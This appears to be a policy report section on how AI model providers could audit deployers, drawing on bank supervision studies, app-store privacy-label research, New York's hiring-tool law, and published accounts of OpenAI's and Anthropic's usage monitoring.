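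Audits also burden small firms more. A company with three employees might lose a week of work to an audit that a large company would hand to its compliance department. A provider could reduce this burden by asking small deployers for less, for example by testing their products before requesting any records. It could also publish the shares of small and large deployers it audits, along with each group's violation rate in random audits, so that customers could see whether the difference in audit rates matches a difference in violations.

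## Natural experiments in bank and investment supervision

Bank supervisors are closer to a model provider's position than tax offices are, because they follow the same firms continuously, while tax offices mostly look at a return after the year it covers has ended. Supervisors collect data from every bank, use it to decide which banks need attention, and send examiners to read loan files and question staff. They rarely choose banks at random, so researchers have looked for natural experiments, events that changed how much attention a bank received for reasons unrelated to its condition. In most of these cases, banks took more risks or reported less honestly when supervisors paid them less attention. There is much less evidence on how banks behave when they only know an examiner might come.

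### Data from every bank, visits on a schedule

US banks file financial returns every quarter, listing their loans, losses and capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first). Supervisors analyse these returns from their own offices, which is called off-site monitoring. Bisetti (2023) describes the collection, verification and off-site analysis of financial statements as a pervasive part of the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks' parent companies.

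On-site examiners grade each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). The grade, called CAMELS, covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A supervisor can use past grades to build an early-warning score that is calculated from each bank's latest regulatory return. Tax offices use past audit results to build risk scores in a similar way. A bank that scores badly may get a phone call, a request for more data or an earlier visit. The supervisor also needs the examinations to detect when the score has stopped working.

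Examiners visit state-licensed banks every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size and condition, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. The largest American banks have examiners on site all year. *Effects of Banking Supervision* (Rezende and Wu, 2014) puts the resources of US federal bank regulators at more than 10,000 people and $2 billion. By comparison, the hypothetical provider, with its 200 audits a year, would reach the average deployer once every 50 years.

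On-site examinations correspond to audits. The returns resemble telemetry in that they cover every bank and feed the score, but they are also partly self-attestation because each bank fills in its own. A bank can therefore report a bad loan as a good one, whereas a deployer cannot misstate how many requests it sent to the model.

### More attention for the biggest bank in the district

The Federal Reserve System has twelve districts, and the Reserve Bank in each supervises local banks with its own staff. A bank of a given size may be among the largest in one district but rank far lower in another. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used these differences in rank to study the effects of supervision in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*. Supervisors recorded 15% to 50% more hours on the top five banks in a district than on banks of similar size outside the top five, according to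 their 2016 summary on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Reserve Bank's blog.

Hirtle and colleagues then matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The top-ranked banks held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, yet they did not grow more slowly or earn less. Their stock returns, however, were lower, in line with their lower risk.

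Matching can only adjust for differences that appear in the data. The leading bank in a district may be cautious for reasons other than supervision, such as a comfortable position in its home market. The recorded hours also mix desk work with visits, so the study cannot show which made banks safer. All these banks already had regular supervision, so the result is more relevant to how thoroughly to examine a firm than to whether to examine it at all.

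A provider might unintentionally create the same kind of natural experiment. If it gave each industry its own audit team, a mid-sized deployer would get more attention in an industry whose team was less busy, and the provider could later compare similar deployers across teams.

### When the examiners quit

*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) examines what happened after a federal agency moved one of its regional offices from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas in 1983. The office supervised thrifts (savings institutions that mainly made home loans) in the agency's ninth district. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, and the move was approved by a vote after Arkansas's delegation in Congress had weakened.

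Most of the supervisory staff resigned rather than move. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of 48 employees left. Only two of the 11 who stayed were field agents, and they had almost 500 thrifts to supervise. Hiring replacements was slow, and new recruits needed years of training. In 1986 the head of the agency brought in 250 people from other districts for an intensive six-week effort, according to Kandrac and Schlusche's slides.

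Thrifts in the district made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital than thrifts elsewhere that faced identical rules. More of them failed, and their failures cost more, partly because the regulator took longer to close insolvent thrifts. In a 2017 draft, Kandrac and Schlusche report that the extra risk-taking stopped after the outside examiners arrived.

Texas's oil boom and bust in these years could explain some of this. But in their 2018 version, Kandrac and Schlusche found none of these patterns at otherwise similar institutions that had a different supervisor, which is good evidence against a purely local cause. Thrifts had only recently gained wider lending powers, however, and may have had more room to expand than other lenders. They also had an unusually strong incentive to gamble, because federal insurance protected their depositors and gave them little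 reason to withdraw money from a reckless thrift.

A provider that audits nobody resembles the ninth district after the resignations, so the arrival of the 250 examiners is more relevant to it than the resignations are. Their arrival suggests that firms can change course quickly once oversight begins. However, 250 examiners for about 500 thrifts is one for every two firms, and no provider is likely to come near that ratio. The slow closures are also relevant because, even if audits deterred nobody, a provider that found violators sooner could end their access sooner, and fewer people would be harmed.

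### What examiners find that the returns miss

Inspectors in Italy visit banks unannounced. In *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019) found that banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing after an inspection, which means admitting that the borrower has stopped paying or probably will stop. They infer that banks tend to under-report losses and keep lending to struggling firms unless somebody audits them. Lending fell temporarily after the reclassifications. The researchers also report that inspected banks changed their lending policies and that the wider economy benefited.

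The study relies on a "quasi-random" selection of banks. The researchers argue that the choice of which similar banks to inspect was close to random, although no lottery was used. The count of reclassified loans may include some sound loans that nervous banks marked down to satisfy the inspectors.

If the researchers' reading is right, errors in the returns banks file also distort the early-warning score, which uses the same figures. A bank that conceals bad loans therefore lowers its own chance of an early visit. A deployer could distort a provider's risk score in a similar way, because although it cannot hide its requests, it writes the instructions in them. For example, a hiring tool that called applicants "documents" and asked the model to sort them by relevance might look like a search engine.

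Some information never appears in regulatory returns. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* reports that after a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place, which raised their risk of failure. The effect was stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its supervisor, as the researchers explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017). They argue that nearby supervisors pick up "soft" information that is hard to put in a financial statement. For a deployer, this might be whether the recruiter who supposedly reviews rankings can explain why she overruled one.

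The driving-time result is useful because it suggests that visits explain the effect, rather than a general change in the regulator's attitude. But a distant supervisor may also visit less often, so the study does not separate the effect of what examiners learn on a visit from the effect of how often they visit.

Automated checks can still achieve a lot when someone acts on them. Brazil's central bank uses software to look for problems in the data banks report, and Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik studied the resulting supervisory actions in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*. Banks responded by revealing inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported, and they tightened credit to less creditworthy firms. This is the closest parallel in banking to telemetry. But a supervisor contacted the bank each time, so the effect comes from the software and the supervisor together.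 A provider that only logged the same inconsistencies, without contacting anyone, should not expect the same result.

Supervisors can also ask many banks about one topic without visiting them. Demartis (2026), a European Central Bank working paper, compared these "targeted reviews" with on-site inspections at large euro-area banks between 2020 and 2024. Both methods increased the money banks set aside against losses on commercial property loans, but the increase lasted after inspections and soon faded after reviews. Supervisors probably inspected the banks they were most worried about, so some of the difference may come from the banks rather than the method. If the same pattern holds for deployers, a provider that writes to all those running hiring tools about human review should plan to write again, and to visit some of them.

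### Whether anything changes outside the inspection

Portugal's central bank carried out special inspections of banks' loans in 2012 and 2013, after the country's bail-out (Central Banking, *Tough inspections help cut zombie lending, paper finds*). The inspections covered, among other things, loans to "zombie" firms, which are no longer viable but survive because a bank keeps lending to them. A bank may do this to put off recording a loss. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, 2023) found that after an inspection, a bank became 20% less likely to refinance such firms, and the firms promptly defaulted.

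An earlier version of the paper by Bonfim and colleagues also reported that banks changed their lending only in the sectors that inspectors had covered. This suggests that a bank whose loans to builders had just been inspected would keep refinancing zombie firms in the hotel sector. The result is discouraging for general deterrence. If the threat of inspection alone changed behaviour, it should have done so in the uninspected sectors too, because the same managers ran both parts of the bank and had fresh proof that inspectors could find such loans.

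This finding calls for some caution, because the published paper's abstract omits it without explanation. The inspections were also a special programme during a crisis, so banks may reasonably have expected that nobody would inspect the other sectors later. A regular programme that chose a different sector each year might have had a wider effect.

A provider should not assume that an audit of one product improves the others. If a deployer sells both a hiring tool and a tutoring app, an audit of the hiring tool may not prompt the deployer to add a missing age check to the tutoring app. The provider could tell the deployer that the next audit may cover any of its products, and then choose the product at random.

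The effect of inspections on uninspected banks is harder to measure, because studies like the Italian one use those banks as the comparison group. If they also cleaned up their loans for fear of being next, the gap between inspected and uninspected banks would shrink, and the study would understate the total effect. The ninth district provides better evidence on the threat of inspection, because that threat receded for all the thrifts at once, including those that examiners would not have visited that year. But thrifts there also lost actual examinations, and nobody can tell how many of the resulting failures came from each change.

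### Two supervisors grade the same bank

All these studies assume that an examination is much the same whoever carries it out. American law makes it possible to test this assumption, because it requires state and federal supervisors to take turns examining state-chartered banks. The rotation is fixed in advance, so neither side can choose the easier banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the grades that the two gave to the same bank under the same rules.

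Federal supervisors lowered a bank's grade almost twice as often as state supervisors did. According to the published abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators*, state supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by raising grades more often. Banks also reported worse asset quality when a federal supervisor was in charge, so their reports depended on who was checking them, as in Italy.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the more lenient a bank's state supervisor had been relative to its federal one, the more likely the bank was to end up in severe distress. State supervisors had therefore missed or ignored real problems, and federal examiners were not simply being too harsh.

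The main sample covered state banks with assets below $10 billion and grades of 3 or better, from 1996 to 2010, so it left out the largest and the most troubled banks. American Banker quotes Seru, one of the researchers, as saying that the results hold when the worst-graded banks are included. A federal downgrade might also prompt a bank to improve before the state examiner arrives, which would explain some of the later upgrades but not why lenient grades predicted distress.

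Lenient auditors weaken deterrence even if deployers never learn which auditors are lenient. In the earlier example, an audit finds a violation 80% of the time, and a 6.25% chance of an audit is enough to deter. If half of the auditors find only 40% of violations, the average falls to 60%, and the chance of an audit has to rise to 8.3%. The same 200 audits can then deter 2,400 deployers instead of 3,200. Bank examiners disagree even though they have long manuals, so a provider's auditors, who work with vaguer rules, probably will too.

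### How many investment advisers get an examination

Investment advisers, the firms that manage other people's money or advise on it, resemble deployers more closely than banks do. There are many of them, most are not examined in a given year, and the supervisor has to choose which ones to examine. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees more than 16,300 advisers.

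The SEC examined 14% to 16% of advisers in each fiscal year from 2020 to 2024, and 13% in 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (2026) takes these figures from the agency's budget request, which estimates 9% for fiscal 2026 and 11% for fiscal 2027, the current year. Eleven per cent is about 1,800 firms. In fiscal 2023 the SEC examined 2,362, according to Private Funds CFO's *SEC*. If advisers took turns, each would wait about nine years between examinations at 11%, compared with less than seven at 15%.

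Staff cuts do not fully account for the fall. The examinations division went from 1,066 full-time posts in 2025 to 942 in 2026, a drop of 12%, while the estimated share of advisers examined fell by almost a third. The budget request does not explain the difference. The percentages also include inspections prompted by tips and inspections of limited scope, so the share of advisers that had a full examination is lower. A provider that published its own audit rate would need to state what it counted as an audit.

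The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) expects more examinations by correspondence as staff numbers fall. This would keep the published examination rate up, but American tax audits by post sometimes reduced later compliance, and an adviser can prepare a written answer more easily than it can prepare for an interview.

The SEC (2026) describes its examination programme as risk-based. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Risk Alert to Investment Advisers*, the SEC analyses industry-wide and firm-level data and the disclosure forms that advisers file. KPMG's *Risk Alert* (2023) adds a firm's activities, its regulatory history, and tips, complaints and referrals. The SEC's new handbook for examined firms also mentions the time since registration and news reports.

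The handbook that the SEC released on 1 October 2026 sets out stages that a provider could borrow for its own audits. Examiners announce the examination, request documents, hold interviews and sometimes visit, then discuss their findings in an exit conference and may send a letter listing deficiencies. WilmerHale's *New Handbook, Familiar Playbook* (2026) notes that staff should approach examinations collaboratively. That suits firms that broke a rule by mistake, which the Danish tax evidence suggests are the most likely to improve.

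In its priorities for fiscal 2026, the SEC also gave precedence to advisers it had never examined, especially new ones, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC’s 2026 Examination Priorities for Investment Advisers*. Like random audits, this sends examiners to firms the agency knows little about, and no firm can count on never being examined. But it does not reveal how common violations are across all advisers, because new advisers may make more mistakes than old ones.

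A provider could easily adopt the same priority, since it knows when each deployer opened its account. To match the SEC's 11%, the hypothetical provider would need to do 1,100 audits a year.

### Legal powers and paying customers

A bank supervisor can demand records and question employees, and a bank that refuses risks losing its licence. A provider's standard terms give it much weaker powers. The effects of bank examinations are therefore probably close to an upper limit for what a provider's audits could achieve with the same number of staff. Resident examiners widen the gap, because they can watch how a bank makes decisions on days when it is not preparing for a visit. (Banks are nearer to a provider's position when they oversee their own technology partners, since they too depend on contracts.)

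The difference in incentives may matter even more. A federal supervisor does not lose a customer when it gives a bank a bad grade, as a provider might when it does the same to a deployer. State supervisors in the US are a partial exception, since they are generally funded by fees from the banks they license, and a bank can switch to a federal licence. Agarwal and colleagues attribute state supervisors' leniency to concern for the local economy and to thinner resources. They found no support for explanations based on corruption, including the hope of a later job in banking. So supervisors can be lenient without acting improperly, because they care about the effects of a bad grade. A provider's auditors will also know that the deployers they audit help pay their salaries.

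A provider could keep its sales staff from influencing which deployers it audits and what the audits conclude. It could test whether this was enough by giving a randomly chosen half of its 160 risk-based audits to an outside firm, for a fee that does not depend on the results. Each half would include about 24 violators. If the outside firm finds 80% of them and the provider's own auditors find 40%, the outside firm will report about 19 violators and the provider's auditors about 10, a difference just large enough to distinguish from chance.

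## Measurements of app stores and other self-declaration schemes

App stores are in much the same position as a model provider. Their power over developers comes from a contract, their heaviest penalty is removal, and they earn a share of the revenue of the apps they police. They ask developers to describe their own apps, and researchers have checked many thousands of those descriptions against other evidence. These checks are the best available measure of the accuracy of self-attestation that nobody routinely verifies. Most of them find apparent errors in more than half of apps, usually omissions, though researchers can rarely tell whether an error was deliberate.

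### Review before publication, removal afterwards

Developers submit finished iPhone apps to Apple, whose staff and automated tools check them against the company's guidelines before anyone can download them. Updates go through the same review. Google describes a similar process for its Play store, with more than 10,000 safety checks on each app and further checks after publication.

The later checks matter because developers can change an app after it has passed review. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), in 2025 the company removed nearly 59,000 apps that it had approved as harmless products, such as calculators or puzzles, and that their developers then altered to commit financial fraud. A deployer can make such a switch more easily, because it never sends the provider a finished product and can turn a tutoring app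 into a companion chatbot by rewriting its instructions to the model.

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives totals for both stages. The table shows them alongside Apple's totals for the previous year, from heise's *Apple's App Store transparency report*, and Google's figures, from Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*.

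| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple: submissions reviewed | 7.7 million | 9.1 million |
| Apple: submissions rejected | 1.9 million | 2.1 million |
| Apple: approved after a rejection | 295,109 | 387,087 |
| Apple: apps removed | 82,509 | 166,899 |
| Google: apps blocked before publication | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
| Google: developer accounts banned | 158,000 | 80,000 |

Apple's app removals doubled, but 72,271 of the 2025 removals came from a clean-up of outdated apps and 90,608 were for fraud. All other grounds accounted for only a few thousand. Apple cited privacy violations in over 443,000 rejections, yet privacy was not among its ten most common grounds for removal. These totals do not show whether review catches nearly all privacy violations before apps are listed or Apple seldom looks for them afterwards.

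### Why a rejection count is not a detection rate

Apple rejected 23% of the submissions it reviewed in 2025. The detection rate also depends on how many violating apps reviewers approved, and Apple publishes no estimate of that. Suppose two stores each reject 200,000 of a million submissions, all correctly. If 210,000 submissions broke the rules at the first store and 800,000 at the second, the first caught 95% of violating submissions and the second 25%, but both would report a 20% rejection rate.

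The count of rejected submissions also mixes serious violations with trivial ones. Apple's reviewers most often cited the guidelines on performance, which cover crashes, unfinished apps and inaccurate descriptions. They cited the safety guidelines in only about 7% of rejected submissions. A developer can also submit the same app several times, and each rejection adds to the total.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Google blocked 26% fewer apps in 2025 than in 2024 and banned about half as many accounts. Google takes this as a sign that its protections discourage malicious developers, but the numbers would also fall if those developers had learned to pass the checks. The invented provider from earlier sections had the same problem when its targeted hit rate dropped. A store could distinguish between the two explanations by reviewing a random sample of approved apps a second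 time. A thousand such reviews would add almost nothing to the 9.1 million that Apple already does, but neither company's published figures include results from such a sample.

App removals are a poor proxy for violations, because developers also withdraw apps themselves. *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications* (2025) used a model to find apps with unsuitable age ratings on Google Play. Within nine months, 45.7% of the apps classed as malpractice had disappeared, as had 29.1% of those classed as correctly rated. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used statistical methods to pick out removed apps that did not look like violators. Under the strictest standard of proof, the selected apps appeared among confirmed malware at less than half the expected rate.

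Timing also distorts the counts. *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (2025) reports that Fuqi and colleagues followed Apple's store daily for a year and a half and found that large removals came in monthly waves. A provider that trained its risk score on closed accounts would have a similar problem, since many deployers leave for reasons unrelated to the rules.

### Harmful apps that passed review

Google bans apps that undress people in photographs, and Apple bans overtly sexual material. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates technology companies, searched both companies' app stores for words such as "nudify" and tested dozens of apps on AI-generated pictures of fictitious women. Its report, *Broken Promises*, lists 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could show the women naked or barely dressed. One had been available for about 11 months and another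 since 2024. After the group shared its findings, Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed 31.

For *Dangerous by Design*, published that April, the Tech Transparency Project searched the app stores again and tested the top ten results for each of seven search terms. It found that 18 of 46 apps at Apple and 20 of 49 at Google could still digitally undress women. The search was aimed at violators, so the combined rate of 40% doesn't measure how common such apps are overall. But the testers used ordinary accounts and only the free features, which shows how much a provider could learn by trying out its deployers' products.

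One of these apps ran on a model from xAI. xAI's own app, Grok, refused to undress the women in the test pictures, but this app produced a topless image on request. Its developer, in Tokyo, told the group "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content" and tightened the settings. If xAI had asked this developer to attest that the app could not make such images, the developer might well have given a false answer in good faith.

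Estimates of how long harmful apps stay available depend on the method. Shen, Vervier and Stringhini (2021), in *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps*, used detections by a Norton security product on 11.7 million devices in 2019 and 2020. For each harmful app, they measured the time between the first and last installation from a given store, which averaged 77 days on Google Play. The true average is probably higher, because an app may be available before anyone in the sample installs it and after the last person does. They also found 3,553 harmful apps that moved between stores, which supports the earlier suggestion that providers should share information about the deployers they terminate.

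In *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) followed 366,617 extensions (small programs that add features to a web browser) in the Chrome Web Store for four years. They could use Google's own judgments of which extensions broke its rules, because Google publishes a label giving the reason when it removes one. Google took months or even years to remove these extensions after the offending version was published.

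Moreno and colleagues also found 17,021 extensions still in the store that were extremely similar to ones Google had removed. A close match does not prove a violation, because criminals sometimes copy legitimate extensions. Still, the researchers checked 180 of the matches by hand and confirmed a violation in each before reporting them to Google. A provider that keeps the data could run the same comparison with little effort, by checking each new deployer's instructions to the model against those of accounts it has terminated.

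### How researchers check a label

Apple introduced privacy labels in 2020 and Google followed in 2022. Developers fill in a form about the personal data their apps handle, and the store displays the answers on the app's page. Google's form has 14 categories, such as location and financial information, and developers report separately what the app collects and what it shares with third parties. Google does not systematically verify the answers, so the labels resemble signed statements that a model provider collects from deployers without auditing any of them. Unlike those statements, the labels are public, so outsiders can check them.

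Researchers compare the labels with four kinds of evidence, all of which can mislead.

| Evidence | How researchers use it | Why a mismatch may be a false alarm | What a match can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy | A language model lists the data types that the policy mentions | Developers write policies broadly and reuse them across apps | The developer may have left the same thing out of both |
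| Code | Software lists the permissions and functions that could give access to personal data | The app may never run that part of its code | The app may load more code after installation |
| Network traffic | Researchers run the app and record what it sends | The form exempts some transfers, such as those to a firm that only works for the developer | The test may not reach the feature that sends the data |
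| Label in another store | Researchers match the same app across stores | The stores define their terms differently | The developer may have made the same error twice |

### What the comparisons found

*PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) compared apps' labels with their privacy policies on Google Play. It reports discrepancies in nearly 53% of 7,770 popular games and 61% of 1,711 other widely used apps. Many apps share a policy, so the percentages appear to be based on one app per policy (3,400 games and 1,254 other apps).

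Labels left out far more than policies did. On average, a game's policy mentioned 82% of the data types its label listed as collected, while the label mentioned only 24% of those in the policy. The 24% average is hard to reconcile with the headline result that 53% of games did not match perfectly. If the other 47% did, the average could not be below 47% unless it leaves out some games, perhaps those that declared nothing in either place. The 53% is therefore best treated as approximate.

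Reused policies explain part of the gap. A developer with a dozen games may write one policy that covers everything any of them does, so each game's label will seem incomplete. When Silva and colleagues combined the labels of all games under the same policy, the labels' coverage of collected data rose by about 9 percentage points, but most of the gap remained.

*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) compared the labels and privacy policies of 6,051 Google Play apps, one category of data at a time. Label and policy disagreed 33% of the time about whether the app collected a type of data, and 31% of the time about whether the app shared that data. In many of the agreements, neither document mentioned the category. Corrected for chance, agreement was only about 0.31 for collection and 0.16 for sharing, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

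The researchers also report that in more than 90% of apps, the label omitted at least one category that the policy mentioned. This figure overstates the problem, because a single error by the language model that reads the policies is enough to count an app. If the model misread each of the 14 categories 5% of the time, independently, an app whose label and policy matched perfectly would still have a 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%, chance of at least one false mismatch. The researchers also treated a vague phrase such as "we may share your information" as an admission that the app shares everything it collects. The category-level figure for collection, 33%, is their most reliable result because neither problem affects it much.

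A policy is itself a self-declaration, so Silva and colleagues also examined the code of about 5,000 games. Labels covered 36.4% of the games' potential accesses to sensitive data, and policies covered 66.8%. Some of these accesses may never happen. The code of 98% of the games could reach location data, probably in part because many games include advertising companies' software libraries and may use only some of what those libraries can do. The code confirmed most of what the labels declared, so the labels' main fault was that they were incomplete.

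Running the apps gives stronger evidence than their documents do, because an app that sends out a phone's location must have collected it. Silva and colleagues report that Arkalakis and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 Android apps and found that 81% had labels that misdescribed their practices. In similar tests on iPhones, Kollnig and colleagues found tracking in some apps labelled as collecting no data.

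Khandelwal and colleagues compared the privacy labels of more than 100,000 apps that were in both stores and found that 60% reported different practices to Apple and Google. Some of these differences arise because the two companies define terms differently. Age ratings, which also rely on developers' answers, differ between the stores too. DreamFace, one of the apps that produced undressed images of women in January, had a minimum age of 9 in Apple's store and 13 in Google's.

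The closest evidence on AI products comes from the early months of OpenAI's store for GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 4,592 Actions, which let GPTs exchange data with outside services. Only 5.8% clearly disclosed the data they collected, and several collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibited. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found multiple "girlfriend" chatbots with a simple search, although OpenAI had banned GPTs for romantic companionship. Neither result suggests that people who build on AI models describe their products more carefully than other app developers.

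### Misunderstanding and deceit

Interviews show that honest developers get the forms wrong. Khatun and Bello report that Li and colleagues watched developers fill in Apple's labels and found that they misunderstood the terms and were unsure what to disclose. Developers who used Google's form told Khandelwal and colleagues that its wording was ambiguous, that keeping answers current took work, and that they struggled to account for the data practices of third-party libraries.

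Some labels also contain errors that a developer would have no reason to make on purpose. Khatun and Bello looked at 3,111 apps without a link to a privacy policy and found that 24% declared that they shared user data but collected none, which is contradictory under Google's definitions. A developer with something to hide would be unlikely to admit to the sharing. Silva and colleagues report a case in which the label disclosed more than the privacy policy. Berni Mobile states in its policy that it collects no personal data, but the label on its crossword app lists approximate location and device identifiers.

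Deceit is harder to document, since developers who lie are unlikely to volunteer for interviews. Silva and colleagues manually inspected the 50 games with the worst scores. Eight came from one developer, who gave each game its own policy address, but all eight addresses led to the same policy, which belonged to another games company. The researchers suggest this could be a deliberate way to evade automated checks. Labels omit much more than they overstate, which is equally consistent with widespread lying and with developers not knowing what the libraries do.

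A provider could learn more about a deployer by pointing out an apparent error and checking again later. Danish taxpayers who seemed to have made mistakes improved after an audit, while apparent evaders hardly changed. Among the undressing apps, DreamFace and another app, RemakeFace, no longer produced nudes when the Tech Transparency Project retested them in April, but they still put women in bikinis, which also appears to break Google's rules. Their developers evidently responded to the first report but made only the changes they thought necessary.

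Vague definitions let a developer give a misleading answer without quite lying. Google's form does not count sending data to a "service provider" as sharing if the provider processes it only on the developer's behalf. Khatun and Bello point out that a developer who classifies every analytics and advertising partner as a service provider can declare that the app shares nothing. Google's guidance rules this out for partners that build advertising profiles across apps, but developers classify their partners themselves. A deployer that must attest to "meaningful" human review can likewise decide for itself what counts as meaningful.

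### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried self-declaration with firms that use AI themselves. Under its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

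For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, so the other 373 employers did not necessarily break it. An outsider cannot tell an employer that uses no such tool from one that has ignored the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

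Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected each group at more than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. This threshold is a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. Most hiring tools may pass, but an employer with a bad result also has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to it, so the published audits cannot show how biased hiring tools are in general. The employers also pay the auditors, an arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

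The city's enforcement did little to correct this. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department in charge had relied mainly on complaints, but candidates seldom know whether software ranked them, so they have little basis for complaining. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. If all 17 were real, the department's reviews caught about 6% of the violations. If the invented provider's audits caught violations at that rate, it would have to audit more than 80% of its deployers every year to deter violations, compared with 6.25% when audits find four violations in five.

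### When a signed statement is informative

How much a provider learns from a signed statement depends on how many violators are willing to sign it. Suppose that every compliant deployer signs. If b is the base rate and L is the share of violators who sign anyway, then

share of signers in violation = b × L ÷ (b × L + 1 − b)

Among the invented provider's hiring tools, b, the share of violators, is 10%. If 90% of the violators sign, 9.1% of the signers are violators, so the provider has learned almost nothing about them. If only 20% of the violators sign, that figure falls to 2.2%, and the deployers that did not sign are excellent candidates for an audit.

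The wording of the question affects L. Almost every deployer will be inclined to answer yes to "Do you meaningfully review each recommendation?" A deployer has to think harder when asked how many rankings its staff changed last month and who changed them, particularly if the provider can compare the answer with its own telemetry or a software vendor's logs. Software can also catch contradictory answers before the deployer submits the form, as Google's could when a developer declared that an app shared data it did not collect.

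The signer of a declaration also has to know the answer. The developer in Tokyo did not know what the model would produce, and many app developers cannot say what data their libraries send. For questions about a product's behaviour, a provider could supply a set of test requests and ask for the product's responses instead of an assurance. A deployer could still fake the responses, but it would at least have run the test.

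New York's experience suggests that the provider should require an answer from every deployer, including those that believe a rule does not apply to them, because a deployer that does not answer has committed to nothing. The provider would also need new answers when a product changes. Meta asks developers on its platform to certify their compliance every year.

The provider's response to an honest "no" also matters. If the provider terminates every deployer that admits to having no reviewer, L will be close to 1. If it gives them 60 days to appoint one and reserves termination for false statements, a violator has some reason to tell the truth. But that reason is weak if nobody checks, so the provider has to audit some signers.

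Those audits would also show the provider how far to trust the signatures. With audits that caught 80% of violations, the provider would expect to find about seven false statements among 100 randomly chosen signers in the hiring tools group if 90% of violators had signed, and about two if only 20% had.

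## What model providers' own monitoring records show

Random audits or repeated questions would show how far to trust a deployer's signature. Telemetry doesn't rely on a signature, and it is the only method on which model providers have published their own records. OpenAI describes how it flags and suspends customers, and Anthropic publishes a count of its bans every six months. These records don't show what share of violators the monitoring finds, but a provider could estimate that share with a fairly small random sample.

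### From a flagged request to a suspended account

A provider can see which organisation's account sent each API request, but it needs the deployer's help to tell one end user from another. OpenAI asks deployers to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, usually a scrambled version of the user's email address or username, so that it can recognise the same person again without learning who they are. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers but does not require them, and it allows products without a login to send a session ID instead. A session ID presumably lasts for only one visit, so a user whom OpenAI blocks could return with a new one.

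OpenAI's *Safety checks* sets out a process that the company introduced with GPT-5 and currently applies to risky biology and chemistry:

1. A classifier sorts each request by risk.
2. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning.
3. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

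When the deployer passes along identifiers for its end users, OpenAI can act against one end user instead of the deployer. It may hold back an answer while it runs more checks, and if it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier. The deployer then has to stop that person from opening a new account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar process for models with strong hacking skills, with human review and warnings before an individual user loses access.

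Large deployers get more flags because they send more requests. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, a deployer that sends 100,000 requests a day gets about 100 false flags a day, while one that sends 100 gets about one every ten days. A provider that ranked deployers by their number of flags would mostly be ranking them by size. The share of requests flagged is a fairer measure, but one dangerous user among a million ordinary ones may barely change it. Identifiers for individual users therefore help a provider choose which deployers to audit, as well as whom to block.

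### Summaries of many conversations

A classifier mostly detects the kinds of violation it was built to detect. Anthropic developed a tool called Clio to look for patterns nobody had specified (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A language model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating what task the user wants done. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy.

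Anthropic runs Clio in two ways. For research on how people use its models, it tells the summarising model to leave out private details, discards groups that come from too few accounts, and has another model remove any description that still contains private information. For safety investigations, it drops the minimum group size and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. These investigations also cover some traffic from API customers.

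Only the safety version is much use for choosing which deployers to audit. A deployer may have just one account, in which case the research version would discard any group of conversations that came from that deployer alone. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio's insights never analyse a specific customer's behaviour, which fits the research version but not the safety one.

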